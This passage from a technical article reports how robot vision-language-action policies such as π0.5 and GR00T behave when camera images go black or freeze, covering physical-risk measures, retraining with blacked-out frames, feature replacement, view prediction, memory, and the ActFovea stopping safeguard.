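| Joint-limit proximity | Either of two arm joints comes very close to the end of its range | Share of episodes |
| Drop | The robot loses its grip on the target, which then falls more than 5 cm in 0.1 seconds | Share of episodes |

A drop counts only if the robot had lifted the target with both fingers and doesn't complete the task within 15 steps of losing contact, so letting go just above the table usually doesn't count. The measures have some false positives, because touching the plate where the bowl belongs can count as unintended contact, and the force measure includes contact between parts of the robot itself.

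How dangerous a policy appears depends heavily on the thresholds chosen. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 policies on LIBERO with normal cameras and stricter limits on object movement. Their rules prohibit moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres or exceeding 200 newtons of contact force, even briefly. Each of the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 disturbed another object in only 2% of episodes with normal cameras. Such rates are therefore useful only for comparing conditions within one study. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) instead builds hazards into the tasks, for example by setting a minimum distance from fragile objects.

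### Similar success rates, different behaviour

These results are for π0.5 with proprioception when the fault was present from the start, with 150 episodes per condition on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Fault | Success | Object disturbance | Sustained force | Excessive joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
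| Wrist black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

The robot failed in most episodes whether its wrist camera image went black or froze. But it disturbed other objects eight times as often with a frozen image as with a black one, and its unintended contact rose from 1.4% of steps to 19.5%. A benchmark that counted only successes would show a 21-point difference in success rate between the faults, but not the much greater physical risk from freezing.

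GR00T's success rates under the two wrist-camera faults were even closer, at 8.0% with black images and 0% with frozen ones. But its joints exceeded a speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with black images and in 82.0% with frozen ones.

Over the first 105 steps of each episode, π0.5 disturbed objects in 23.3% of episodes with a frozen wrist image and 2.0% with a black one. Failed episodes run longer than successful ones and give the robot more time to hit something, but that doesn't explain a difference this early. Reduced movement with the black image doesn't explain it either, because the average size of π0.5's movement commands was about the same under both wrist faults.

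### How a frozen image leads the arm astray

To see when the behaviour changes, Suh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the direction of each commanded hand movement and the direction at the same step of a normal run. Cosine similarity is 1 when the movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The table gives median values for policies with proprioception.

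| Fault | π0.5, steps 0–19 | π0.5, steps 50–79 | GR00T, steps 0–19 | GR00T, steps 50–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene black | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Scene frozen | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Wrist black | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Wrist frozen | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

For the first second, a policy with a frozen wrist image moves almost exactly as it normally would, because the image is still nearly correct. Two and a half seconds into the episode, its movements have almost no relation to the normal ones. A likely reason is that the frozen image, unlike a black one, keeps showing the target at its original distance however far the hand has travelled. The policy may then keep commanding an approach that the arm has already made, pushing the arm into objects or towards its joint limits.

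The delay also appears in the joint speeds. When the wrist-camera fault began after the gripper closed, GR00T without proprioception exceeded a speed limit in 58.7% of episodes with a frozen image and 2.0% with a black one. In the first 50 steps (two and a half seconds) after the fault began, the two rates differed by less than five percentage points, and for π0.5 they did not differ. A shorter freeze might therefore end before most of the dangerous motion starts, but Suh and colleagues did not test one.

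### Faults before and after the grasp

Starting the fault after the gripper closed made a large difference for three of the four faults. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, again with proprioception.

| Fault | π0.5, from start | π0.5, after closing | GR00T, from start | GR00T, after closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene black | 23.3% | 66.0% | 44.7% | 72.7% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
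| Wrist black | 21.3% | 77.3% | 8.0% | 58.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0% | 69.3% | 0% | 26.0% |

A later fault is also shorter and leaves less of the task to do, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. But these advantages barely helped when the scene camera froze. This may be because a scene image frozen after the grasp still shows the gripper where it picked the object up, while the real gripper is on its way to the plate. A frozen wrist image still shows the fingers around the object fairly accurately, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper.

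A separate test supports this explanation for π0.5. Suh and colleagues gave the policy a current image from one camera and an image ten frames older from the other, then checked which image its actions matched better. When the policy also received proprioception, its actions followed the scene camera in 23.0% of cases early in the episode but in 61.5% while the robot was carrying an object. GR00T still followed the wrist camera slightly more often than the scene camera during transport, which may be why a late wrist freeze hurt it more.

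### Drops and the value of proprioception

Freezing was the more dangerous fault for joint speed and collisions, but black wrist images caused far more drops in policies without proprioception. These are the shares of episodes with a drop when the fault began after the gripper closed:

| Policy | Proprioception | Clean | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
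| π0.5 | Yes | 1.3% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | No | 1.3% | 9.3% | 2.0% | 28.7% | 6.7% |
| GR00T | Yes | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| GR00T | No | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 42.7% | 6.7% |

Without proprioception, the difference between black and frozen wrist images is 22 points for π0.5 (95% confidence interval 8 to 39) and 36 for GR00T (24 to 48). With proprioception, the differences are two or three points and could be due to chance.

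The robot state in these tests includes the positions of the two fingers, so a policy with proprioception can still detect that its gripper is closed around something when the wrist image goes black. A policy without proprioception loses its best evidence of the grasp. Its gripper commands become erratic, and it can close the gripper too early or open it at the wrong time. A wrist image frozen after the grasp keeps showing closed fingers, which probably makes the policy more likely to keep the gripper closed.

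Noisy proprioceptive readings had almost no effect in LIBERO-RIG, but those robots had working cameras. Proprioception becomes useful when a camera fails, although it can't replace everything in the image. Suh and colleagues tested this by making parts of the simulated scene invisible to one camera without changing the physics. With the whole robot hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 50.7% of episodes with proprioception and 13.3% without it. With the objects hidden from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% either way. A policy can use joint readings to locate its hand but not the objects, and neither version used the scene camera to make up for the missing wrist information.

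Proprioception still made the failed episodes somewhat safer when objects were hidden from the wrist camera, reducing π0.5's unintended contact from 12.6% to 9.5% of steps. But when the wrist image was frozen from the start, unintended contact was higher with proprioception (19.5%) than without it (12.6%).

### Ten trials per condition on a real arm

The real-robot tests used π0.5 on a WidowX arm that had to put a black block in a bowl. Each fault lasted the whole trial. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with a black scene image and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial when the wrist image was black or frozen. Without proprioception, it also failed all ten trials with each scene fault.

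The success rate again did not reflect some physical problems. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the arm touched something it shouldn't have, which never happened with normal images. With a black wrist image, the arm failed with or without proprioception, but it came closer to a joint limit without it. Its closest approach was typically 0.007 radians (less than half a degree) without proprioception and 0.167 radians (about 10°) with it.

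In simulation, freezing the camera image drove joints towards their limits, but the real tests didn't consistently reproduce this. The real arm's controller restricted the size of each movement and kept the joints within soft limits, which may have reduced the difference.

### Training with black frames

Developers can train a policy to finish its task without one camera by blacking out that camera's images in some of the training data. Suh and colleagues did this in 20% of π0.5's training samples. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Spatial for policies that use proprioception, with camera faults present from the start.

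| Blacked out in training | Clean | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Scene camera, 20% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Wrist camera, 20% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either camera, 10% each | 94.3% | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

The training did not measurably reduce success on clean images, and it almost eliminated the drop caused by a black scene camera. It also helped with freezing, even though the training images contained no frozen frames, perhaps because the policy learned to rely less on that camera. But training for one camera's failure did not help when the other camera failed. Training on both kinds of blackout protected against both, but it removed most of the improvement under freezing.

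The rows for the scene camera and for either camera are averages of two training runs. With a frozen scene camera, the two runs of scene-camera training scored 45.3% and 60.7%, so one trained policy may not represent its training method well.

The results for GR00T were similar. Blacking out its wrist camera during training raised its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 8.0% to 93.3% when that camera went black, but the rate stayed at zero when the camera froze.

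Training also had mixed effects on physical risks. For π0.5 with proprioception and a frozen scene camera, it cut object disturbance from 25.3% to 6.0% of episodes over the first 105 steps. Without proprioception and with a frozen wrist camera, training reduced excessive joint speed from 2.93% to 0.39% of steps but raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the robot still never completed its task.

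Retraining seems to help mainly by changing how the network combines its inputs. When Suh and colleagues moved only the retrained vision-language backbone into the original policy, success with a black scene camera rose from 22.7% to 90.0%. Moving only the image encoder and its connecting layer raised it to 38.0%, and moving only the part that generates actions raised it to 26.0%. Shifting the original policy's attention towards the working inputs, to match the retrained policy's proportions, added less than five percentage points.

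An alternative is to train on old images directly. In one test, 5.7% of the training images were replaced with earlier ones while the released π0.5 policy was trained further. Success with a frozen scene camera rose only from 0% to 7.3%, and success with a frozen wrist camera stayed at zero. This policy was trained on far fewer altered images than the policies trained with black frames, so the comparison doesn't show that training on old images works less well.

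### Replacing a failed camera's features with an average

Feature replacement also aims to finish the task, but without retraining the policy. For camera c and vector position p, Suh and colleagues averaged the image encoder's vectors h from N normal images I₁ to I_N:

h̄(c, p) = (1/N) × [h(c, p, I₁) + … + h(c, p, I_N)].

When the software detects a fault, it replaces the failed camera's vectors with these averages. The policy then avoids the false information in a frozen image and the unfamiliar vectors that a black image produces, but it still receives no current information from that camera.

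The table gives π0.5's success rates without and with replacement for four onsets, in 150 episodes each.

| Onset | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.7% → 64.7% | 6.0% → 68.0% | 23.3% → 24.0% | 0% → 26.0% |
| Random moment | 44.7% → 74.0% | 10.0% → 72.0% | 39.3% → 32.7% | 0% → 34.0% |
| Grasp | 60.7% → 76.7% | 7.3% → 76.7% | 76.7% → 50.7% | 68.7% → 47.3% |
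| Holding the object | 88.0% → 82.7% | 31.3% → 83.3% | 86.7% → 66.7% | 74.7% → 71.3% |

Replacement helps most when the scene camera freezes, raising success by at least 50 points at every onset. It lowers success considerably when a wrist-camera fault begins at the grasp. With a freeze, this is probably because replacement discards an old image that still shows the held object accurately. The decision to use the average would therefore need to depend on which camera has failed and what the robot is doing.

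The effect of replacement on object disturbance also depends on the fault. When the scene camera was frozen from the start, replacement reduced object disturbance by 15 percentage points over the first 105 steps. When the scene camera was black, replacement nearly tripled success but doubled object disturbance, from 6.7% to 13.3% of episodes. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image makes the robot move less, while the average image makes it act as if it had a valid view. Results also varied between policies. For GR00T, replacement raised success with a frozen scene camera but lowered it with a black one.

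The software flagged a fault when every pixel was zero or when the image was identical to the one from the previous query. This rule works in a simulator, but a hand over a real lens usually lets in some light, and the sensor adds noise, so a detector on a real robot would need a less strict one.

### Predicting the missing view

A system can predict what the failed camera would have shown, rather than insert an average. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MINT, a method that combines prediction with training on missing views and aims to finish the task.

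When the wrist camera fails, MINT estimates the motion between the last two images and extends it forward. When scene cameras fail, it uses a world model, a network that predicts new images from the robot's actions. This model also predicts the wrist image, which MINT can check against the real one. If the two differ too much, or after 64 steps at most, MINT stops using the predicted scene images and marks the view as missing. The policy then relies on its training with missing views.

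The tests of MINT used MAIL-Bench, a benchmark of 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Each policy first attempts a task with all cameras. If it succeeds, the benchmark reruns the same scene and permanently removes a camera view after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy took the first time. The table shows GR00T N1.5's success rate in these reruns, averaged over the tasks. "Clean training" means the same amount of extra training without missing views.

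| Lost view and onset | Original | Clean training + prediction | Missing-view training only | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, 30% | 16.5% | 29.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrist, 60% | 37.7% | 58.0% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Scene, 30% | 24.7% | 31.6% | 40.5% | 50.4% |
| Scene, 60% | 40.7% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 59.1% |
| All, 30% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| All, 60% | 12.4% | 27.9% | 33.4% | 36.9% |

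Training on missing views accounts for most of the benefit. Prediction adds about ten points when the scene cameras fail early, but little in other cases. Each world-model prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as a GR00T query, plus 9.2 gigabytes of graphics memory. For π0.5, MINT made no measurable difference when the wrist camera failed at 30%.

When a camera fails, MAIL-Bench discards the queued actions and queries the policy immediately, so these results don't include the effect of executing actions chosen before the failure. The benchmark scores only task success, so it doesn't measure whether a robot acting on predicted images hits more objects. Its software can simulate a camera that recovers, but the official score doesn't include that case.

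### Training the policy to use all its inputs

Shikada and colleagues used a training method called targeted modality dropout to keep a two-armed robot working through brief camera dropouts. This method, too, is meant to let the robot finish the task. It also made the robot's movements smoother during the dropouts. When a new chunk of actions arrived, the ordinary policy's commands changed 3.1 times as much for a chunk computed without images as for one computed with them. For the policy trained with targeted dropout, the ratio was 2.3.

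The choice of which input to hide during training appears to matter. Shikada and colleagues trained a comparison policy by hiding images, instructions or motor currents at random. It succeeded in only four of 30 trials even with working cameras, and at the end of training it gave 95% of its attention to images, compared with 37% under targeted dropout. However, the comparison policy also lacked the added loss term that spreads attention over the inputs, so the random choice may not be the only reason for its failures.

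The method requires retraining and may reduce precision. In the five failed zipper trials with working cameras, the robot never grasped the pull tab. Reduced reliance on images might explain this, though five trials are weak evidence. Shikada and colleagues did not test a camera that stays off, so their results can't be compared directly with the simulation results for lasting blackouts.

### Remembering what the camera last showed

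A policy with memory could continue its task by using what it saw before the fault. Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, tested this idea on simulated arms. In one version, the memory h at step t is

h(t) = tanh(W₁ h(t−1) + W₂ o(t) + b),

where o(t) is the current observation, or zeros if it is missing, and the network learns W₁, W₂ and b. When observations disappear, the memory continues to change based on its previous value.

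The table gives success rates when the policy received every observation and when it received a random half of them.

| Task | MEMBOT, all | MEMBOT, half | No memory, all | No memory, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| Close a drawer | 54% | 62% | 63.5% | 37.3% |

Noronha and Liang report that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its best performance with half the observations, but on two of these three tasks it kept less than 10%. Memory helped more when fewer observations were missing. With 80% of observations available, MEMBOT pressed the handle in 62% of episodes, compared with 20.4% for the policy without memory. MEMBOT needed a separate stage of training, and it lowered the success rate on the drawer task when no observations were missing.

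The experiment also differs considerably from a camera fault. The observations were lists of 39 numbers, including the exact positions of objects, rather than images, and each step's observation disappeared independently of the others. When half are missing, a gap lasts two steps on average. A robot whose camera stays black would have to remember the scene for much longer, and its memory would become outdated if anything moved.

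*SmoLSTM* (2026) applies a similar idea to camera images. A policy with memory may still learn to ignore it, because the current image is usually enough to predict the next action. To prevent this, SmoLSTM's training hides the whole observation at 15% of steps and each sensor separately with 10% probability.

### Stopping when the images are no longer reliable

The methods above all try to finish the task. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a safeguard that can also stop the robot. It uses the arm's joint readings and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move. If the arm moves but the image stays the same, the image is probably out of date.

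ActFovea's response depends on whether the camera problem looks recoverable. For a short delay, it shifts the image towards the predicted gripper position and checks the resulting actions before the robot executes them. For a frozen feed, it may move the arm back slightly once before stopping it. It keeps the last gripper command, so a robot holding a cup should not let go of it.

Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 on all four LIBERO suites, using 2,000 episodes per condition. ActFovea raised success from 76.2% to 86.0% when both cameras lagged by three frames, and it didn't lower success with normal images. When both cameras froze permanently, it stopped the robot in every episode, after an average of two further actions. Without the ability to hold or stop, the robot continued for an average of 259 actions after the software detected the freeze.

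Stopping the robot when its cameras froze meant failing every such task, but π0 completed only 3.05% of them without stopping. A rule that stopped the robot whenever any camera froze would lose many more successes, since π0.5 completed 69.3% of tasks when only its wrist camera froze after the gripper closed.

A simpler safeguard pauses the robot whenever images are old or repeated. Under a constant three-frame delay, this kept the robot from finishing any task. With frozen cameras, the safeguard held the robot still at 96.55% of queries, but Yu and colleagues counted every episode as unprotected because it never signaled a final stop. The scores of 100% for ActFovea and 0% for the simpler safeguard therefore overstate the difference in how much the two robots moved.

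"Safe" here means the arm moves very little after the software detects the fault. Yu and colleagues did not measure collisions or drops in these tests and don't claim a formal guarantee against collisions. ActFovea can let the arm move again once it receives enough fresh images, but the frozen feeds in the experiment never recovered, so the results don't show how well the robot would resume its task.
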